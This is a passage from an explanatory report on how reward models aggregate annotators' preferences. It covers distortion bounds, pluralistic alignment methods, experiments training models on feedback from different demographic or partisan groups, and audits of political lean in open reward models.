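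None of these works documents annotators misreporting their preferences to steer a reward model. The false claims on Mechanical Turk were attempts to get work. The closest observed behaviour is in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), where participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Across five studies, people changed how they played to teach an AI the behaviour they wanted. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and payouts were between $1 and $6. However, these players had no political side to defend and weren't comparing chatbot answers.

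*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand how a developer combines their judgments. Most annotators probably don't understand this. To vote against B, the union's supporters would need to know that B was A's main rival, which they couldn't tell from a single comparison. One person's labels also have little effect on the combined reward, and an employer may drop an annotator whose choices look odd. Organised misreporting seems more plausible when a developer invites the public to rate answers on a known controversy, because campaigners could then tell their supporters how to vote.

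### How much value can comparisons lose?

Even if everyone is honest, a trained model can serve people much worse than the best possible model would. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by distortion, which is the average value people would get from the best possible model divided by the average value they get from the trained one, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that the trained model could deliver only half the achievable average value.

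They assume that each person values every answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(u_A-u_B)}}$$

Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the values of the two answers to that person, and $s$ is how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

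$$D = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

For ordinary RLHF without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most $D^2$.

| $s$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
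| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because their choices reveal less about how much better one answer is than another. If someone picks the better answer 73% of the time, we can infer something about the size of the difference, since a smaller one would bring the rate closer to 50%. But when someone nearly always picks the better answer, however small the difference, we learn only which answer is better.

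The proof relies on a small group with a lot to gain. With $s = 5$, suppose that 4.8% of people value one answer at 1 and everyone else values it at 0. The small group values every other answer at 0, and everyone else values each of them at 0.02. The first answer wins half of its comparisons, like all the others, so nothing in the data favors it. Yet its average value is 0.048, about 2.5 times the others' average of 0.019.

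The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the distortion of ordinary RLHF grow exponentially in $s$. The example that shows this has three answers, and most comparisons involve one that the starting model almost never gives. The scores of the other two then depend mainly on how they did against that answer, although the trained model effectively has to choose between those two. The example needs a large mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the two match.

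An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest possible distortion in all the settings studied. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving each answer a single score. In the strike example, A beats both rivals by 60% to 40%, so Nash learning without a drift penalty would always give A, the answer the 40% like least. Low worst-case distortion for the whole population therefore doesn't always protect a minority.

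Distortion also measures how good a moral answer is by how much people value receiving it. An annotator who believes that strike-breaking is wrong might deny that being valued makes an answer correct.

### Other rules, and what they give a small group

The rules below would handle the same honest rankings differently. Where a rule requires a measure of how much each person values an answer, the table counts a first place as 2, a second place as 1 and a last place as 0.

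| Rule | Answer to the driver | What a small group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | B | Influence in proportion to its share of the judgments |
| Nash learning | A | Nothing, if a majority prefers one answer to all others |
| Separate answers for each group | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | Its own favourite |
| Best result for the worst-off group | B | The same weight as a large group |
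| Avoiding answers that divide people | B | Some protection from answers it dislikes |
| Jury | A or B, depending on the voting rule | As many seats as the organiser gives it |

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method that gives different groups different answers. It extends the best guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, and needs only one comparison from each person. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. Both figures are small, which suggests that real losses can be far below the theoretical worst case.

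The method has to know which groups a user belongs to, and it works best when members of a group want the same thing. Political groups may not meet that condition, since annotators' recorded traits explained little of their disagreement in the harm ratings. On moral questions, giving groups separate answers would also mean telling union supporters that crossing a picket line is wrong while telling everyone else that opinions differ.

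MaxMin-RLHF, a method that Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse, gives priority to whoever would be worst off. Under this rule, B wins the strike example because it gives every annotator at least 1 point, while A and C each leave some with nothing. If the model can vary its answers, it does better by giving A a third of the time and B two-thirds, which gives each group an average of 1.33 points. When the rule applies to groups, their size doesn't matter, so 2% of the population can have as much influence as the other 98%. The result therefore depends heavily on which groups the developer lists. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that people can manipulate this method by misreporting.

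A distributional reward model does not need a list of groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number, for example a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted probability that people prefer A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range means that people probably disagree about the answer. Developers can then judge each answer by the bottom of its range, which counts against answers that some people strongly dislike.

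They tested this on conversations that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling the model which. On 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. One of the distributional models, which judged answers by the bottom 1% of the range, did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, and GPT-3.5 had relabelled half of the data, so the result doesn't show that the method would protect a group of people.

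It would not help every minority, either. If poorer students value information about the Pell Grant while other students find it slightly annoying, ratings of an answer that mentions it will have a wide range, and a cautious developer would be even less likely to choose that answer. Careless ratings can also widen the range, so a few annotators who answer at random could block an answer nobody objects to. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes and reserving methods that represent different views for genuine preferences.

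Developers can also train a language model to reproduce the split in opinion. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) did this with a small model and American survey questions. On questions outside the training set, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A model that matched the split would give a minority's view about as often as people hold it, though any one user might see only one side.

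In jury learning, developers model annotators individually and let a chosen panel of these models vote on the answers. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a version in which each juror is a set of personal weights over six moral foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. An answer gets a number from −2 to 2 for how well it fits each foundation. The juror's reward is the sum of each number multiplied by the matching weight:

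$$R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_6\phi_6$$

The system can estimate a new juror's weights from a few comparisons, without retraining the rest. Each juror then ranks the answers and casts one ballot, so jurors who feel strongly about everything don't get extra influence.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using juries of 30. When all jurors came from the same century, four voting rules produced the same answer in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so in only one of three. On gender equality, the mixed juries usually chose the 16th-century favourite when the rule emphasised first-place rankings, and the 20th-century favourite under Borda count. Even with a balanced jury, a developer still has to choose a voting rule, and that choice may decide the result.

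Freedman set the simulated people's weights by hand, so the experiment can't show how well six foundations describe real annotators. If the coalition account is right, the foundations would describe annotators badly, because each simulated person applies the same weights whoever benefits. The bus strike poses the same problem for these weights as for moral foundations theory, because a typical present-day conservative in the simulation gives loyalty a weight of 0.7 and a typical progressive gives it 0. An annotator who condemns strike-breaking by a bus driver but excuses it in a police officer would need two sets of weights, unless the model had another feature to represent which side the answer helps.

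## Does changing who annotates change what a model learns?

In theory, recruiting more annotators from one group can reverse which answer a reward model favours. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that under certain assumptions a model trained on pooled comparisons benefits or harms people, on average, as much as if a randomly drawn annotator had answered each question. Under those assumptions, whoever recruits the annotators also decides how much each group counts. How much a real model changes depends on how much the groups' judgments differ and how much of that difference the model learns.

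### Letting different groups pick a model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test that didn't involve training a model. It used ratings from 1,500 people from 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models and scored their answers. The researchers drew random samples of participants, picked the model each sample rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Some samples were representative and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.

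In the American data, small samples were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Samples of men tended to choose worse for the population than representative samples did. Samples of white people chose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative samples, but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model, shown alongside three others, was people's favourite only 45% of the time.

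These groups could only choose among finished models, which differ in style as well as in values. Kirk and colleagues found that participants gave higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to refusals, so two groups might choose different models for reasons unrelated to morality. A stronger test would be to train copies of the same model on different people's ratings.

### Seven models trained on contrasting groups

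Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on prompts about gender in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They used a language model without safety training to write the answers because they wanted some to be offensive. For variety, they told it to answer some prompts as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the answer accepted the premise and blamed their upbringing.

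The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five of the 1,761 answers, so an answer had about three raters. Participants rated whether each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, helpful and stereotypically biased, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 5,475 ratings of each quality and 27,375 in total.

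The groups differed on some qualities. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. The last column below converts the odds ratios into percentages, assuming the comparison group is evenly split on the answer.

| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing if 50% of the comparison group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
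| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants | White participants | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |

People in their fifties were also less likely than the youngest participants to find answers helpful. These seven differences came from 70 comparisons, but all had p-values of about 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 70, so most of the differences are probably real. Politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on toxicity ratings.

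The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. The comparison of male and female groups used toxicity ratings, and the others used ratings of emotional awareness. The researchers trained the models with DPO on pairs of answers in which participants had rated one better than the other. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and classified each as emotionally aware or not.

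| Models compared | Quality | Average difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative feedback | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black feedback | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female minus male feedback | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware. Training on everybody's ratings of emotional awareness improved that score by 0.083, so the effects of politics and ethnicity were more than half as large as the effect of training. Gender mattered less, since training on everybody's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between female and male feedback.

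None of the group differences carried over to the other quality. For example, the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). But training on everybody's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness did, so the two qualities are related. The groups' differences therefore had a narrower effect than their shared judgments, although a small spillover could have gone undetected.

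### Group stakes or different standards?

People in the same group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much people who rated the same answer disagreed, and $D_e$ is how much they would have disagreed if the ratings had been shuffled at random. For toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. A value of 0.38 means that people of the same gender disagreed 62% as much as they would have by chance. The published figures do not cover emotional awareness, which the political and ethnic models were trained on.

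The low p-values also overstate the certainty of the group effects. All seven models in a contrast learned from the same ratings, so their similar results suggest that the effect doesn't depend on the model, but they can't show whether other women or other conservatives would have produced it. The 138 Black participants, for example, supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and a few unusual raters could have influenced the result. One useful check would be to split the women into two random halves and train a model on each. If those models also differed by 0.035, the gap between female and male feedback would be weak evidence of a gender effect. None of the study's four experiments includes this comparison.

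Black and conservative participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers than White and liberal participants did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower emotional awareness scores to the models trained on their ratings. Perhaps those models learned to write answers that Black or conservative readers would find emotionally aware but GPT-4o-mini would score low. Two human experts checked 50 of GPT-4o-mini's scores and agreed with 85% of them, but the groups who supplied the feedback never judged the resulting models. The experiment therefore supports the claim that feedback from different groups produces different models, but it is much weaker evidence that liberal feedback produces more emotionally aware ones.

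The groups may also have used the rating scale differently. A tendency to rate everything higher is an unlikely explanation, because if every conservative added half a point to every rating, the order of the answers in each conservative training pair would stay the same and DPO would learn the same thing. Other habits could change what it learns. A group that gives nearly everything a 4 or 5 provides less information about which answer is better. Groups may also interpret "emotionally aware" differently, just as annotators do with "helpful". One group may look for warmth and another for an answer that identifies the user's feelings.

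A group stake is most plausible in the gender result, because many of the prompts insulted women, who have something to lose if people come to accept such insults. But women may also notice hostility that men miss because women have experienced more of it. It is harder to see what either party would gain if people considered a chatbot's answer emotionally aware.

The data could support a better test of the coalition account. If conservatives were defending their side, they should have been especially lenient towards answers written in the voice of a Republican voter. The regression controlled for differences in toxicity between instructions, but it did not test whether the effect of a rater's politics varied by instruction. Conservatives and liberals gave similar toxicity ratings on average (odds ratio 0.94, p = 0.50), but opposite biases towards Republican and egalitarian answers could have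 cancelled out.

### Does it help to keep every rating?

Participants gave different ratings to the same answer in about 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling this disagreement and concluded that developers should preserve it. That conclusion needs checking because the five training sets differed in size. The sizes below follow from the study's totals.

| Method | Material available for training | Change in toxicity |
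|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 ratings | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 answers | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 answers | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 answers | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | About 260 answers | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, but it also supplied about three times as many ratings. Keeping only unanimous answers did poorly, but that result is even harder to interpret because the method discarded about 85% of the answers. A fair comparison would give every method the same amount of data.

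Averaging and majority vote start from the same number of answers, but averaging did much better. This is probably because averaging uses all three ratings, while majority vote works badly with three raters and five options. If three people chose at random, all three would give different ratings 48% of the time. The researchers broke such ties randomly, so majority vote often meant using one person's rating, and it had nearly the same effect as always using one person's rating.

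So the experiment is good evidence against discarding information, but it doesn't show that the model learned minority views. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average of 3 can come from three ratings of 3 or from ratings of 1, 3 and 5. The researchers also measured only toxicity, which could fall whether or not the model reflected the dissenters' views.

Other technical choices had similar or larger effects, and two of them changed toxicity more than switching between male and female raters did. The first was the rating scale. Training on the five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a version that kept only "agree" and "disagree", though that version also lost the neutral ratings. The second was the training method. In training for both qualities at once, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. GRPO is a reinforcement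 learning method in which a model writes several answers and learns from those that score above their average. Since DPO has no separate reward model, the group effects don't show how much of the same pattern an ordinary reward model would learn.

### Feedback from simulated partisans

Most people accept that insulting women is wrong, so these prompts don't test what happens when annotators disagree about the rule itself. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) used political questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. For each of 500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, a language model wrote eight answers. Simulated Democrats and Republicans then served as the annotators, ranking the answers by how many real members of their party had chosen each option.

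The researchers trained two copies of the same model with DPO, one on feedback that was 90% Democratic and one on feedback that was 90% Republican. Then they gave both copies 160 new questions.

| Model | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

The researchers repeated the procedure five times for each model. Every time, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were, on average, relatively more popular with Democrats. Some of the differences in the table may still be random, because the researchers did not measure how often two copies trained on the same mix of annotators would differ. Under a gentler training setting, the copies differed much less often, on 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

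A political lean can spread to subjects no annotator has judged. Törnberg and colleagues removed all the training questions on one subject, such as economic policy or immigration and culture, and tested the copies on that subject alone. The two Qwen copies still chose different answers on 34% to 40% of questions, depending on the prompt's wording, and differed in the expected political direction. The Mistral copies differed in the expected direction reliably only on economic questions, and the direction for GPT-OSS varied. Some of these tests were small, with just eight questions on foreign policy.

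Replacing each side's feedback with judgments from the whole population removed most of the difference between the two copies. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, the copies differed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own side. This fell to 16.9% when half of the feedback was replaced and to 3.8% when all of it was. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the steady decline is what we would expect from the changing mix of annotators.

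The simulation makes group differences much sharper than they would be in a real annotator pool. Simulated Democrats always preferred the available answer with the most support in their party, so they never disagreed with each other. Suppose that 70% of real Democrats and 30% of real Republicans support a policy. In a real pool that was 90% Democratic, $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$ would prefer the answer supporting it. In the simulated pool, 90% do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap would be 2.20 instead of 0.66. Törnberg and colleagues call the lopsided pools a stress test and don't present the results as an estimate for actual products.

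The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a partisan pattern from training and extend it to new questions. It can't show that annotators judge by party, because the researchers built that assumption into the annotators. A search found no experiment that trained models on judgments of contested moral questions by real people from opposing parties.

In a further test, the researchers trained each model on a balanced mixture and stated the user's party in every example. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19% to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3% to 4%. A model that is told the user's group can therefore learn to give each side a different answer, even when the annotator pool is balanced.

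If companies train on their users' ratings, the mix of people giving feedback could also change without anyone recruiting annotators. Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. In their own simulation of 5,000 users and four models, small political differences between the models grew when users cared enough about political fit and each model learned strongly from its own users. The differences largely disappeared when all the models learned from the same pooled feedback. Whether anything like this is happening depends on how companies use ratings, and they mostly keep that private.

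### Do other views come along with neutral preferences?

Annotators might influence a model's opinions even when they judge ordinary requests, if their preferences about wording or tone are linked to their politics. Researchers tested this in a small experiment using PRISM conversations in which participants could talk about anything. They excluded conversations in which participants had chosen to discuss values or controversies. For each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), they trained a copy of a small Qwen model on about 600 pairs of answers judged by raters from that country. They then gave the four models international survey questions on politics, religion and society.

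The models did not detectably learn their raters' opinions. Scores for how closely a model's answers matched a country's public opinion were all between 0.70 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. Every model matched American and British opinion better than Chilean and Mexican opinion, whoever had supplied its feedback. The model trained on British preferences even matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the model trained on Chilean preferences did.

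There were faint signs of a difference in style. The models differed on three of the 22 features tested, where about one would be expected by chance. The American-trained model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British-trained one used more question marks. A classifier that used all 22 features to identify which model had written a text was right 53% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

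This is weak evidence that neutral preferences are harmless. The model had only half a billion parameters and little training data, so its existing leanings could have hidden a small effect. Nationality is also a poor proxy for political side, since each country has people on both sides of most moral disputes. If left-leaning and right-leaning Americans prefer different styles, an experiment that pools them would miss the difference.

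Models can learn national differences when the data are about values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a preference data set built from an international values survey. Compared with strong alternatives, training on it reduced the error in matching a target country's cultural profile by up to 27.7%. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more representative of their national values. The contrast with the neutral conversations suggests that the content of the comparisons matters at least as much as who makes them, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

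Training a model on apolitical preferences can change its political answers in ways that have little to do with the people who hold those preferences. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer sports teams from America's coasts and another to prefer teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both moved well away from the original model's political views, but they usually moved in similar ways and showed no clear lean to either side. A researcher who had trained only the coastal model might have concluded that it had absorbed the politics of coastal fans. To show that annotators' views caused a change in a model's opinions, a researcher therefore also needs to train a model in the same way on a different group's preferences.

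Outsiders can't easily make that comparison for commercial chatbots. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement in preference data, cites Chalkidis (2025), who found that after 2022 the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training.

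## Whose opinions do existing reward models favour?

Some developers publish their reward models, so researchers can test which opinions those models score highly. Of the two main audits, *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven open reward models came closest to the opinions of less educated people in the American South. The other, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), found that three open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. The same model could produce both results, even though the South mostly votes Republican. Neither finding shows that annotators were the cause.

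### Comparing rewards with survey answers

Elle used 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of 60 groups of Americans, such as Catholics, widowed people and people with family incomes below $30,000. One question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four options from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". The reward model received the question, the list of options and one option as the answer, and scored that answer. After scoring every option, Elle turned the rewards into shares with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two answers:

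$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

If the four options have rewards of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, their shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Elle treats these shares as the model's opinion and compares them with a group's answers.

Suppose 10% of a group chose the first option, 20% the second, 30% the third and 40% the last. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps along the list that people would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. Here it is one step. With four options the largest possible distance is three steps, so the match is $1 - 1/3 \approx 0.67$, where 1 is perfect. Elle averaged this figure over all the questions:

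$$\text{match} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W_q}{N_q - 1}\right)$$

Here $W_q$ is the distance on question $q$ and $N_q$ is the number of options.

The seven models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between two models' rankings. Besides Southerners and less educated people, the models matched people with low incomes and supporters of "other" political parties well. They matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views poorly. Each of the 60 groups is defined by a single trait, so the finding about less educated Southerners seems to combine separate results for region and education.

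When Elle ranked only the political parties, the average correlation between models was 0.83, but the models could still be split on which of the two main parties they match better. There are only four groups: Democrats, Republicans, independents and others. If two models both rank "others" first and independents second, but rank Democrats and Republicans in opposite orders, their correlation is still 0.8. If all seven models had the same top two, with four putting Democrats third and three putting Republicans third, the average correlation would be 0.89, which is higher than Elle found.

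Elle also tested whether instructions could change whose opinions a model matched. Some prompts told the model to answer as a member of a group, some began with a short self-description, and others included an already answered survey question about the trait that defines the group. The effects were small, and in most cases the models matched a group better without the instruction. This is only weak evidence that the models' opinions are fixed, because a standard reward model learns from records that don't mention the annotator, which gives it little chance to learn how a Republican or a widow would rate an answer.

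### Scoring statements from left and right

Researchers already had evidence of a political shift in language models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, found that base models' opinions were closest to those of moderates and low-income Americans, while those of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) later reported that open models also moved left of their base versions after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Fulay and colleagues asked whether reward models could contribute to this shift.

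GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and was asked to keep the style and length similar. In an example from MIT News' *Study*, the left-leaning statement is that the law should mandate paid family leave to support working parents, and the right-leaning one is that family leave should be voluntary and up to employers. All three reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The lean was strongest in the largest model, UltraRM, but the three were trained on different data, so size may not be the reason.

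The lean varied a lot by topic. In the table below, a positive number means left-leaning statements scored higher. Each figure combines the overall lean in the researchers' regression with the adjustment for that topic. The two columns use different reward scales, so figures should only be compared within a column.

| Topic | Models trained on preferences | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
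| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Animal rights | 1.36 | 0.01 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

On the bus strike, these models might well give a higher score to the answer that supports the union. The taxation result is harder to explain by loyalty to the left, since taxes are one of the main issues on which left and right disagree. But the reversal is small, and the models could have almost no lean on taxation.

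Because a language model wrote the statements, the two sides may differ in more than their politics. "Support working parents" has a warmer tone than "determined by employers", and warmth alone could raise a score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that ten leading reward models gave higher scores to positive words when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever. Fulay and colleagues checked a sample of their statements for political content and quality, but that wouldn't remove a difference in tone. Researchers could test for this by writing the right-leaning statements warmly and the left-leaning ones coldly, then measuring how much of the lean remains.

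### A political lean without political preferences

Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models without human preference data. They trained each of three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, on four sets of true and false answers. The sets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and simple statements that language models wrote. One true statement was that the British Museum is in London, and one false statement was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa.

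The reward models still gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and data set. Larger models usually leaned further left.

Reward models that never learned from annotators' preferences also lean left, so something else can produce the lean. In reward models that are trained on those preferences, annotators could strengthen or weaken a lean that would exist without them.

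Political content in the factual data is an unlikely cause. The researchers found it in about 2% of the examples in one data set and less than 1% in the others, and removed what they found before training. They also tested whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared some feature of style, such as more negative words, by training a very simple model that used only short sequences of words. On the data set of simple statements, this model's lean resembled that of the larger models, so style may explain their lean there. Its lean didn't resemble theirs on the other three data sets, where at least eight of the nine larger models leaned left.

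The 12 results aren't independent, because all the models came from the Pythia family and scored the same political statements. A quirk of Pythia or of the statements could have affected all of them. One possible source is the base model, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models inherit some of their base model's values. Another is that, on some topics, people on the left may be more likely to make claims that resemble the true statements in the training data.

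The factual models also differed from models trained on preferences in which topics they leaned furthest left on. Models trained on preferences leaned furthest left on climate and animal rights, where the factual models hardly leaned, while the factual models did so on labour unions. Whatever made the factual models lean left may therefore explain only part of the lean in ordinary reward models, and preference data could also contribute. That effect could come from annotators' politics or just from the material they judged. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified documents in open training sets, including a preference data set, as left- or right-leaning. A reward model could learn a lean from such documents if the better-written answers happened to come from one side.

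### How the same model could produce both results

Different choices of model can't fully explain the disagreement between the audits, because both included UltraRM. Both also included a DeBERTa-based model from OpenAssistant, though in different versions. If UltraRM ranked the groups in Elle's audit roughly as the other models did, it matched Southerners well there, even though it had the strongest left lean in the other audit.

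This is possible because the audits measure different things. Fulay and colleagues tested which of two statements a reward model scores higher, while Elle's measure also depends on the difference between the scores. Suppose a survey question has one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and 85% of liberals but 45% of Southerners choose the left-leaning one. The table shows how well a reward model matches each group, depending on how strongly it prefers that answer.

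| Reward gap in favour of the left-leaning answer | Share for that answer | Match with liberals | Match with Southerners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.97 | 0.57 |

With a reward gap of 0.2, the model scores the left-leaning answer higher, but most people in the group it is closest to prefer the other answer. Multiplying all its rewards by ten would make liberals the closest group without changing which answer it scores higher.

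The spread of reward scores differs greatly between models. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. The variance of the scores was about 12 in one model and less than 0.001 in another. Two answers one standard deviation apart would have softmax shares of 97% and 3% in the first model, but both shares would be within one percentage point of 50% in the second. Neither model was in Elle's audit, but the same problem could affect any comparison based on softmax shares. Elle points out that language model training depends on which answers score higher than others rather than on the scores themselves. The ranking of groups, however, can change when only the scale of the scores changes.

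### Do flat scores favour divided groups?

A reward model whose scores are nearly equal will seem to agree with any group whose answers are spread evenly over the options. Suppose it gives four options 25% each:

| Group's answers to the four options | Match |
|---|---|
| 30%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 0.97 |
| 70%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.65 |
| 5%, 5%, 20%, 70% | 0.65 |

The model doesn't favour any answer, but it matches the divided group far better than the two united groups. It matches the united groups equally well, although they disagree with each other.

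Some groups are easier to match than others, so Elle is wrong to argue that all groups would have similar average ranks if the models had independent preferences. Even a model that strongly preferred a random option on each question would tend to favour some groups. People who all choose the second of four options are on average one step away from a random option, while people who all choose the first are 1.5 steps away. Over many questions, seven models with unrelated random preferences would therefore all match people who give middling answers best. This could explain why groups with extreme political views ranked poorly.

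There is good evidence that flat answers from language models have misled researchers in this way. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. Many models, especially small ones, tended to pick the option labelled "A" whatever answer it stood for. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were almost evenly spread. The answers of models trained to follow instructions varied more, but were still generally closer to an even spread than to the real population's answers. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to real people's, but even they were closer to the census data than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

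Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used and that Elle's questions come from. The models' answers again seemed closest to those of the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. These were people with low incomes among income groups and moderates among ideological groups. Elle's reward models also matched people with low incomes well and people with extreme views badly, as one would expect if the models' scores were fairly flat.

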